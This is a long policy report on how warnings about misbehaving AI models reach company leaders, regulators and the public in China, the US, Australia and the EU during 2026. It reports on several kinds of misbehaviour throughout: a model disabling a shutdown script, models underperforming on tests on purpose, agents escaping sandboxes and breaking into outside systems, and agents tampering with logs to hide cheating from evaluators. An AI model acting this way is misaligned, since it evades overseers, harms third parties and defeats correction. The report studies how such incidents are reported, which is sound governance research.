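AI agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for instance by running code or sending emails. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists the security risks of agents as including data poisoning, algorithm manipulation, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control". The last term seems to refer to an agent going wrong during a task, which is less serious than people permanently losing the ability to correct or stop an AI system.

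Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* describes rules that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and says that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. But *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, classes the rules as a policy document. If so, a company doesn't break the law just by ignoring them, though regulators are unlikely to overlook it.

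### Framework 3.0

The Chinese government has discussed the danger of losing control of AI since September 2024, when the first version of its AI safety framework said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces these changes and quotes Xi as saying in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

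The third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published it after working with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The previous version's acknowledgments included Alibaba and Huawei (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The companies know more about the technology than the regulators do, and they helped write the standard by which regulators may judge them.

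TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats misbehaviour by models as something that already happens. It warns that a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation in order to finish a task, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box gives examples from industry reports:

- A model that was told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task.
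- A model that recognised a test performed worse on purpose or disguised what it had done, to get a more favourable result.
- A model that wanted a better score exploited a flaw in its test environment, broke out and intruded into real systems outside.

The box doesn't name any models or companies. The regulator therefore knows in general terms that models do these things, but it is unclear whether the regulator would learn that a particular Chinese model had recently done one of them. Officials have been more willing to name foreign models. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named two American models as possible threats to the country's critical infrastructure.

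The framework calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of this improvement could exceed what people can foresee and control. It names promoting innovation as the first priority.

TC260's framework grades risks by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. According to the Korean OhmyNews commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, there are five levels, and each industry is to work out its own detailed rules. A model still in the laboratory would score low on deployment and perhaps on use, however it had behaved in testing, so its grade would depend heavily on how the company rated its intelligence. For agents, the framework recommends a unique identity, only the permissions the task needs, human approval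 for high-risk operations and withdrawal of all credentials when the agent is retired.

Monitoring has three layers: the company assesses itself, a third party verifies the assessment and regulators make spot checks. Li Yangchun, of the CAC-linked China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described them in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster. If the third party sees only what the company gives it, the first two layers will fail together. In the same report Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still urgently needed routine professional tests of safety guardrails and tests for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components.

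Companies are to have internal procedures for detecting, locating and dealing with problems in an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that the state could build on "One Plan, Three Systems", the emergency management system it has developed since the early 2000s. But in December 2019, that system still depended on Wuhan to report its early COVID-19 patients.

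Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new technology under supervision, may do more for candour. Under the framework, they are meant to leave room to make and correct errors. According to OhmyNews, the framework also sets conditions under which participants escape liability. In the reporting model, this lowers M, the penalty for bringing bad news, but only for companies that have joined a sandbox.

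### Which of the rules bind

Framework 3.0 is guidance, and nobody can be fined just for departing from it. In 央视新闻's television interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. A regulator could therefore cite the framework when acting against a developer, but an engineer cannot use it to force a developer to report.

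| Measure | Status | Bearing on alarming behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting measures, 2025 | Binding | Serious cybersecurity incidents go to the authorities |
| Policy on agents, May 2026 | Policy document | Developers should detect and stop misbehaving agents |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Describes deception, escape and refusal to shut down |
| Agent identity standard (GB/Z 185-2026) | Published as a guidance standard | Helps to trace which agent did what |
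| National standard for agent safety | In drafting in mid-September 2026; mandatory once issued | Could turn some of the guidance into duties |
| General AI law | Under study in August 2026 | Unknown |

The agent safety standard could make the most difference. Brian Tse, who heads the safety research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the final text requires companies to record and report agents' attempts to escape a test environment, it would cover behaviour that the 2025 measures probably miss. If it only sets design requirements, a company could comply without reporting what its model did in training.

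### Who could check a company's account

Britain and the United States have government institutes that test advanced models. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), started in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions. Its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

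Singer and colleagues found that the main job of the China AI Safety and Development Association was to represent China abroad, and that in June 2025 it showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models. They thought the government supported it largely to gain a part in international discussions. The association's leaders claim official backing, but its exact relationship to the government is unclear. An engineer with a safety warning would have had no obvious reason to bring it to the association.

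Several of its members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. Some tests cover dangers such as advice on making hazardous chemicals. Others check for content that might harm China's image, and the quality is sometimes hard to judge.

Another institute led by the industry ministry began recruiting companies in July 2026 to build a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. A test for deception might fit under value alignment or trustworthiness, but none of the six is about models escaping control. The companies would also help design a test that they will later have to pass.

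China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure the American developer Anthropic has advocated, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Outside testers in China therefore examine a model after its training is over.

But most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A university in Beijing, a rival company or a foreign laboratory can therefore test these models without asking the developer, much as an embassy in Beijing could measure the city's air. Concordia AI, for example, monitors 47 advanced models from around the world and presented its latest findings in Shanghai in July, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). However, outsiders cannot learn from the weights what happened during training, and some models behave differently when they recognise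 a test.

Scientists can also reach the Party without going through a company. On 30 September 2026 Zeng Yi, who directs a safety institute under the Beijing city government, published an article in *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Party's training school for officials. He wrote that nobody should deploy an AI more intelligent than humans until scientists had confirmed that people could control it. He argued that AI's "Chernobyl moment" was a matter of time if the world kept covering up problems in "information silos". Colville thinks that many of these ideas will be new to the newspaper's readers. Zeng could say this openly because he was writing about AI in general, not one Chinese company's model, and using American companies' troubles as his evidence.

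### What the companies have disclosed

Chinese developers have published more about misbehaving models than the rules require. Much of this material concerns reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding agent may look up the answer to a problem instead of solving it. Developers run such agents in a sandbox, a test environment isolated from other systems, and some agents look for a way out to get the answers.

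Colville collected what the companies' technical papers and posts of 2026 say about this.

| Company | Disclosed behaviour |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A model that had been denied access to GitHub, a code-sharing site, reached it another way; it also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems |
| Moonshot | Early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training |
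| Xiaomi and Z.ai | Agents used network access available from the sandbox to look for answers |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 tried to leave the sandbox for answers, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was more inclined to do so |
| MiniMax | Reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots; nothing about sandboxes |

No company reports a model breaking out of a properly configured sandbox or causing a security incident at another organisation. Colville adds that no outside evaluator has produced evidence of either. The word "properly" matters because a developer can describe almost any escape afterwards as a configuration error. DeepSeek's model got past a refusal through a channel that somebody had left open.

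The Alibaba paper also measured only whether models tried to leave, not whether they succeeded. It is still unusual because Alibaba tested a competitor's model and published an unflattering result. A rival has a strong incentive to search for failures, though it may also choose tests on which its own model does well.

A paper on ROME, an agent trained by a team linked to Alibaba, gives the best-documented account of who first knew about a failure. During training, the agent tried to reach other systems and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, without being asked to do either. The team did not notice this from its own training measurements. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alerts about traffic from the training servers, and the team at first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. It found the cause only when it matched the times of the alerts with records of the agent's actions.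 HK01 was probably referring to ROME when it listed an agent that mined cryptocurrency without its engineers' knowledge among incidents that were no longer rare in 2026.

The firewall worked as a small independent reporting channel inside the company, because it was meant to catch intruders and the staff who monitored it had no model of their own to defend. A similar alert could help managers learn about a failure that engineers would rather not report, but the managers would still decide whether to tell anyone outside the company.

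One likely reason developers publish these findings is that a paper on reward hacking earns credit among researchers. A Qwen team wrote in June that reward hacking was an inevitable result of training hard towards an imperfect goal. That description makes it an interesting technical problem that every laboratory shares and for which nobody in particular is to blame. Soviet engineers wrote about the RBMK's control rods in a similar tone. In the reporting model, R is positive and M is close to zero, but only for behaviour that can pass as a normal difficulty of research. A company whose agent had broken into a hospital's computers could not write about it in this way.

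What companies publish can also change quickly. Z.ai kept a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said that it listed only those already public. It later removed the ledger, and now says on its website that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that such channels depend on the will of the government, whose rules control how companies disclose vulnerabilities. The change probably leaves Beijing no less informed, and may even give it the findings sooner, but outsiders lose a way of seeing what the model can do.

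### Findings from outside about Kimi

Foreign testers have supplied some of the most awkward evidence about Chinese models. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test sandbox of the British government's AI Security Institute. Colville describes an August test by an American start-up, Frontier Security. The sandbox was misconfigured and let the model reach a list of websites including GitHub, and Kimi K3 went straight to GitHub. The two reports may concern the same test. Visiting a website that the sandbox allows is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous than defeating a barrier. But Moonshot had written about its difficulty in controlling the agent without mentioning that the agent tended to leave the sandbox in search of answers.

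Moonshot has also begun a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to give dangerous help with killings and biological weapons, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. The case involves people misusing a model rather than a model acting against its developer. The company announced the review after the outside researchers had published their findings. Moonshot's staff may have known of the problem earlier, but the 2025 measures would not have required them to tell anyone, because a dangerous answer in a test is not a cybersecurity incident.

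The victim of an attack can be an outside source too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and the public first heard of it from Hugging Face. A Chinese victim, like a Chinese developer, would be required to tell only the authorities. Colville concludes that in China both the developer and the victim are less reliable sources for the public. The authorities, however, could hear of an attack from either one, and the victim would have no reason to protect the developer.

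### Speaking up inside a company

Many Chinese AI companies have no whistleblower policy, according to Colville. Without one, an engineer has no promise that the company won't fire him for reporting a problem after his manager has decided to stay silent. He can bypass the manager by calling the 12387 line, but it was set up for cybersecurity incidents, so an official who takes a call about a model that cheated in a test may not know what to do with it.

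Even a little-used line could help. In the earlier illustration, the leadership hears of a problem through the company 15.4% of the time. Suppose an engineer calls the line in one case out of ten, and his report reaches the leadership 80% of the time. The chance that the leadership hears by either route rises to 1 − (1 − 0.154) × (1 − 0.08), or about 22%. This increase is nearly as large as the one the company route would get if both government offices were perfect.

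It is hard to persuade one engineer in ten to call. If only five people had access to the records, the company could quickly work out who had used them. Framework 3.0 is guidance, which does not bind employers, so it could not protect AI engineers as the revised disease law protects people who report an outbreak.

Politics may also make it riskier to report a safety failure. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. CNA reports that the state newspaper China Daily described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. An engineer in Hangzhou who warned that his company's model was becoming uncontrollable would be repeating, in part, an argument that China Daily had just called an American manoeuvre. He could defend himself by quoting Xi's own statement that AI must stay under human control. It is unclear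 how managers would weigh the two.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. The proposal would ban exports of the 14 technologies in the prohibited category and require a licence for the 26 in the restricted category. ChinaTalk (2026) explains that the public has a month to comment, so neither the bans nor the licence requirements are law yet. However, a requirement to register any export of a listed technology in advance took effect immediately and lasts until the revised list comes into force.

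In a later issue of his newsletter, Colville counts 23 of the 40 as AI-related. The prohibited group includes AI with powerful cyber capabilities, shown by high success rates in writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and copying itself. The restricted group includes advanced models that meet any one of three tests.

| Test for a restricted model | Chinese models that meet it |
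|---|---|
| Training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | None so far; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| In the world's top ten on a recognised ranking, for instance of performance or usage | Depends on the ranking, which the draft does not name |

Restricted models released with open weights would get "automatic licences". A commerce ministry spokesperson suggested that a company could report a release and export immediately, and Colville expects open releases to continue much as before. He thinks the aim is to monitor exports more than to obstruct them, though the ministry could later use the licences to delay or block a release. No such route is described for prohibited technology. ChinaTalk points out that the draft exempts what is already public, which gives companies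 an incentive to release large models before the rules become final.

### A reason not to look

Under the draft, alarming behaviour in a model would have legal consequences. For example, a company that finds its model is good at escaping sandboxes may be unable to release it abroad. This could give developers a reason not to measure the ability, or not to report it. No company is known to have skipped a test for this reason, but the draft is too recent for evidence either way, so what follows is inference.

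Let p be the chance that a model has the banned ability, L the loss if the company can't export it, and B the value to the company of knowing, which includes the chance to train the ability away. Let t be the chance that somebody else would discover the ability after release, and N the extra penalty for having exported a banned model without testing it. A company that tests and reports honestly can expect B − pL. One that doesn't test can expect −pt(L + N). Testing is the better choice when

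B + p × t × N > p × (1 − t) × L.

The table assumes that p is 0.3, L is 10 and B is 1.

| Situation | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No export ban (L = 0) | 1 | 0 | Test |
| Ban, and nobody else would find out | 1 | 3 | Don't test |
| Ban, and outsiders would find out half the time | 1 | 1.5 | Don't test |
| The same, with an extra penalty of 10 for not testing | 2.5 | 1.5 | Test |
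| Ban, and outsiders would find out 80% of the time | 1 | 0.6 | Test |

A company that tests its AI and hides the result is in a worse position than one that never tested, because an employee can leak the result. Officials working under death ceilings for accidents at least had a count to manage, but an AI company may be safest if it has no record at all.

The effect would probably be small. Developers need to catch agents that cheat, since an agent that looks up the answers learns little from its training, so B may be large. They will also see many escape attempts in their ordinary records, even without a special test. The ban targets high success rates in attacking systems, and a model that once escaped a badly configured sandbox might fall well short of that. A company that unknowingly exports a banned model could also be punished, which gives it a reason to find out before exporting.

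The ban is more likely to affect published papers than internal tests. At present DeepSeek can, without penalty, describe how its model got around a refusal. Once the ban is in force, an official could use the same paragraph as evidence when deciding whether the model can be exported. The company's lawyers might well ask for it to be removed, and readers would then not learn of behavior that the engineers knew about.

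The draft could also weaken the check that open weights provide. If a model stays in China because it is too capable, foreign laboratories can't download and test it, so the check weakens for exactly the models that most need outside testing. Beijing could make up for this by having its own experts test every advanced model before release, provided they did not work for a body whose success depends on exports. It could also promise that if a company reports an escape attempt to the CAC, the report will not be used against it in a licensing decision. The commerce ministry may not accept that, because it would have to decide without some of the best evidence.

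## Incidents at American AI companies in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Engineers at these companies can change employers or talk to journalists, and nobody will imprison them for telling their managers that a test went wrong. If reports of these incidents still reached executives slowly, authoritarian rule can't be the only cause of such delays.

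### When each party found out

| Incident | Break-in | Company knew | An authority heard | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | European Commission, by 21 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
| OpenAI agent on Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | 24 September |
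| Anthropic models at three organisations | April onwards | By 24 July | European Commission, by 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | July | Date not published | 18 September |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | 11 May–2 July | Not known | European Commission, by 7 September | Early September |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to examine what their agents had been doing. On 20 July they compared evidence with Hugging Face and found that it matched.

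In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and read some non-public files. The affected agency didn't notice. OpenAI found the breach in a review of its agents' past runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company hadn't written to the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

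Anthropic also began its search because of Hugging Face. It reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs, Fortune (2026) reported. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* adds that the company began on 23 July, suspended its cyber evaluations the same day and had found all three incidents by 24 July. One dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months before the company found it.

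Accounts of the Google case differ. Irregular, the security firm that ran the tests, says it notified the relevant laboratories in late July, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Google says it detected the incidents itself that month, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Google published nothing about them until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google said it saw no need for public disclosure because the model had stopped each time it identified the systems as real and nobody was harmed.

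Four outside security researchers exposed the German case when they found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had made 14,666 edits to a wiki for software developers, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). It isn't clear whether OpenAI already knew.

If h is the date of an incident, k the date the company knew and p the date the public learned, the public's wait is

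p − h = (k − h) + (p − k).

The first part measures how late the company learned, and the second how late it told.

| Incident | Before the company knew | From knowing to telling the victim | From knowing to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 29 days | 43 days |
| Anthropic (earliest incident) | 85–114 days | 3 days | 6 days |
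| Google | About 2–3 months | Not known | About 7 weeks |

In all four cases the company took longer to discover the incident than to disclose it. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of the July incidents within a week of understanding them, but OpenAI took six weeks to disclose the Medicare incident, and Google took seven weeks to disclose its own, after a reporter asked. The Hugging Face attack was already public when OpenAI discovered its part in it, so the chance that someone would discover a concealment (q in the reporting model) was high. For the Medicare portal q was close to zero, and OpenAI still told the agency, though late.

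### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

The 9-day figure for Hugging Face is based on the assumption that "the company knew" on 20 July, but some of its employees had seen signs of trouble much earlier.

On or around 26 May an internal team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders investigated another alert, found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and shut the system down. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

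OpenAI writes that the agents' message board and the significance of their communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. It acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states that the company missed warning signs or failed to act on them.

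Upward reporting therefore failed in a private company in California, and there is no evidence that anyone was afraid. The on-call staff investigated and gave an opinion, but they mistook the agents' behaviour for a limited problem with one test, much as the RBMK's designers described the control rods' effect as known and small. The company also had a reason to continue the run, because it needed the results to decide which safeguards its next models required. None of the people who saw one of the three signals seem to have seen them all or been responsible for putting them together.

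Fear or commercial pressure may still have played a part, but nobody has investigated this. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the failure. It gives the period they could study as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Either way, they could not look at events in May, when OpenAI's staff first noticed something wrong. OpenAI has given the only account of who knew what inside the company.

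### An email to Services Australia

At a senator's request, a minister tabled documents on the Medicare case that also show what happened after the company told the government. They include almost 100 pages of messages, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on them.

At 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, OpenAI emailed the public tip address of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency's security team found the email about 36 hours later. After the weekend it confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact and, on 15 September, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. The minister's advisers heard on 17 September and the prime minister's office on 19 September, nine days after the email. OpenAI had taken 29 days to report the breach, and Kwon said the company had wanted to understand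 more of the facts first. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

The messages show that officials considered publicity at every stage. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff noticed that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents and wondered whether it would publish this one too. The agency's head of information security said he would seek an agreement that neither side would publish without the other. He may have had the normal reason for delay, wanting time to secure the system, but an announcement by OpenAI would also have embarrassed the government.

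Publicity also spread the news inside the government. The next day the minister's office urged him to contact Australia's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". He had not yet thought of involving the institute, the one body whose job was AI safety. It was brought in because the aide expected journalists or the opposition to ask for dates.

### California's threshold

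The main American law on reporting such incidents is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold".

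The reason lies in the definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, count four categories of reportable incident. Three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or more than a billion dollars of damage, much as China's 2025 measures grade incidents by damage. The remaining category covers deception by a model, and sets three conditions:

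- The model deceives its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face attack arguably met the second condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception. They were less sure of the first, since nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI's report of 26 August disclosed that the models had sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from an evaluator. This disclosure strengthens the case for reporting, but it came sixteen days after Snow spoke. The third condition would still be hard to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited damage. New York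 and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way.

If the 15-day rule had covered all these incidents, the deadline would have been 4 August for Hugging Face and 8 August for Anthropic, and both companies disclosed the incidents well before then. OpenAI's deadline for the Medicare breach would have been 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. Google's would have been about 15 August, more than a month before it confirmed anything. The rule would have made the most difference to the less dramatic incidents, which a threshold based on harm is least likely to include. It would not have shortened the longest delays, because the 15 days start only when a company discovers what happened.

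The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, according to another law firm, O'Melveny. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day on having its models review past incidents, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about two days of that work. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

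SB 53 also requires developers to regularly send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These could reveal alarming behaviour before it harms anyone.

### Protection for people who report

SB 53 also bars developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

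This is close to an independent channel, because a report can reach the board without the reporter's manager approving it. But a report can take a quarter to get there, so if someone on the team that noticed the agents' behaviour on 26 May had used such a channel that day, the directors might not have heard until late August, six weeks after the break-in. The employee would also have needed to believe that the behaviour pointed to a catastrophe, but the on-call staff who saw more of it a month later did not think it justified stopping a test.

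The bill lost its protection for contractors during its passage, according to an official analysis for the California Assembly. The change matters in cases like Google's, in which an outside testing firm had the evidence and says it raised the alarm. The firm's employees would have to rely on other laws if a client or their own employer objected.

A 2019 EU directive requires member states to protect workers who report breaches of EU law, which now includes the AI Act. Because the directive protects people who report breaches, an engineer who saw a model deceive its testers might not qualify if the company had no duty to tell anyone. It is also uncertain how much the directive would help someone employed in San Francisco.

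### What the EU heard

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had published their first incidents, both of which were break-ins by their models. Even so, Commission officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. In California, officials concluded that state law didn't require a report of the larger break-in.

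The record since August is mixed. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the German wiki but declined to say when it arrived. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident, although the EU's AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

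The Commission can also request information without waiting for a report. By 1 September it had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers. In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews story cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), while lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

The research organisation GovAI published a policy brief on these rules, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, on 18 September 2026. The brief notes that the public had learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, victims and the companies themselves, even though several jurisdictions already required reports. It makes seven recommendations. The table pairs each with an incident that it might have changed; the pairings are an inference and not GovAI's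 own.

| Recommendation | Where it might have mattered |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI's signals of 26 May and 27 June |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Hugging Face, Medicare, Anthropic and Google, which all involved models under test |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents | Hugging Face, where OpenAI limited what the investigators could study |
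| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | The four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Medicare and Anthropic, which came to light only through old records |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Google's seven weeks of silence |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share lessons | OpenAI's return to testing on 7 July |

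A safe harbour spares a developer who reports promptly some or all of the penalty. This lowers M, the loss a messenger suffers for bringing bad news, but it is hard to combine with investigations meant to hold companies responsible. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) looked at incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability. Aviation separates the two by having the Federal Aviation Administration regulate airlines while NASA, which cannot fine an airline and can promise anonymity, runs the agency's voluntary reporting system. Wei and Heim add that regulators may prefer not to receive reports that would reflect badly on the regulators themselves.

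Arnold and Llerena worry about the same incentive that China's draft export controls create. If a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and no rule says how thorough they must be, it can avoid reporting by assessing less. They suggest setting minimum standards for assessments and letting companies anonymize their reports and combine them with others. In urgent cases they would accept a brief notice immediately and the details later, which would also have suited the Medicare case. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

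### Outlets for company staff

American AI employees have also warned the public directly. An Anthropic researcher quit publicly in September over the risks of AI. The company's lead safeguards researcher had left in February. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for slower development. A former OpenAI employee spoke anonymously to Mission Local about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits but that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

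Signing a letter with a thousand others is much safer than reporting a particular test, since a company could hardly dismiss them all. The signatories' views were also close to those of some of their bosses, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Both men backed a slowdown in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

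But the letter and the resignations expressed opinions about where AI is heading. No incident in the first table is known to have been revealed by an employee, though the Google case may be an exception, since someone must have told the Wall Street Journal about it. It is therefore hard to tell how an American company would treat an engineer who told a reporter that a named model had deceived its testers last week.

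Legislators can question a company, but they depend on whom it sends. Altman declined to appear before the Australian inquiry on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon came instead, apologised and said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. The hearing revealed that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was reviewing tests back to November 2025.

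### How much outsiders did

These cases support the view that companies under commercial pressure have their own information problem. Delays of weeks or months occurred without political repression. A company has an incentive to finish its tests and release its model, while reviewing old records for embarrassing discoveries brings in no revenue.

The facts came out within months, largely because Hugging Face announced the attack. The announcement helped OpenAI recognise its own agents, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. On 27 July Anthropic notified the partner that had run its tests, and in late July, probably as a result, Irregular alerted other laboratories about their models. If Hugging Face had reported the attack only to a regulator, as a Chinese victim would have to, Anthropic might not have known to search.

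Outsiders are effective partly because there are many of them. If each of 100 affected organisations independently had a 1% chance of noticing and announcing an intrusion, the probability that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Some were more likely to notice than others, but a company whose agents have broken into that many organisations can't expect all of them to stay silent.

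This protection doesn't extend to behaviour that stays inside the laboratory. No outsider could have noticed that OpenAI's models had tampered with their logs to fool an evaluator, and the public knows about it because OpenAI published it. The company also volunteered the six incidents of September, but it left out the Medicare breach, which it had known about for a month. Most of the 100 organisations it has contacted remain unnamed. The public knows only about cases that somebody discovered or a company disclosed, so the true delays are probably longer than those in the table.

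Telling the public about an incident is also different from reporting it to the government. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and none of these companies is known to have had a legal duty to inform the federal government. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records of the Hugging Face attack, with little success.

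## Whether engineers in a state AI programme would report alarming behaviour

China's most advanced models come from companies, so a state AI programme there is partly hypothetical. It could be a project the government runs directly, like the early atomic bomb programmes, or today's companies under closer official control. Either way, an engineer who sees a model deceive its developers has to decide whether to tell a superior, who then has to decide whether to tell the next one up.

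Some writers expect officials to suppress reports of alarming AI behaviour. But a leadership that fears losing control of AI might make sure it hears about such behaviour, and secrecy and competition might keep engineers quiet under any government.

### Why Drexel and Kelley expect suppression

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Center for a New American Security, expect China's haste to make an AI accident more likely there than elsewhere. They open with the example of Chernobyl. While the superpowers were watching each other's missiles, the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War happened at an obscure power plant, where simple safety measures failed and an authoritarian government bungled the response.

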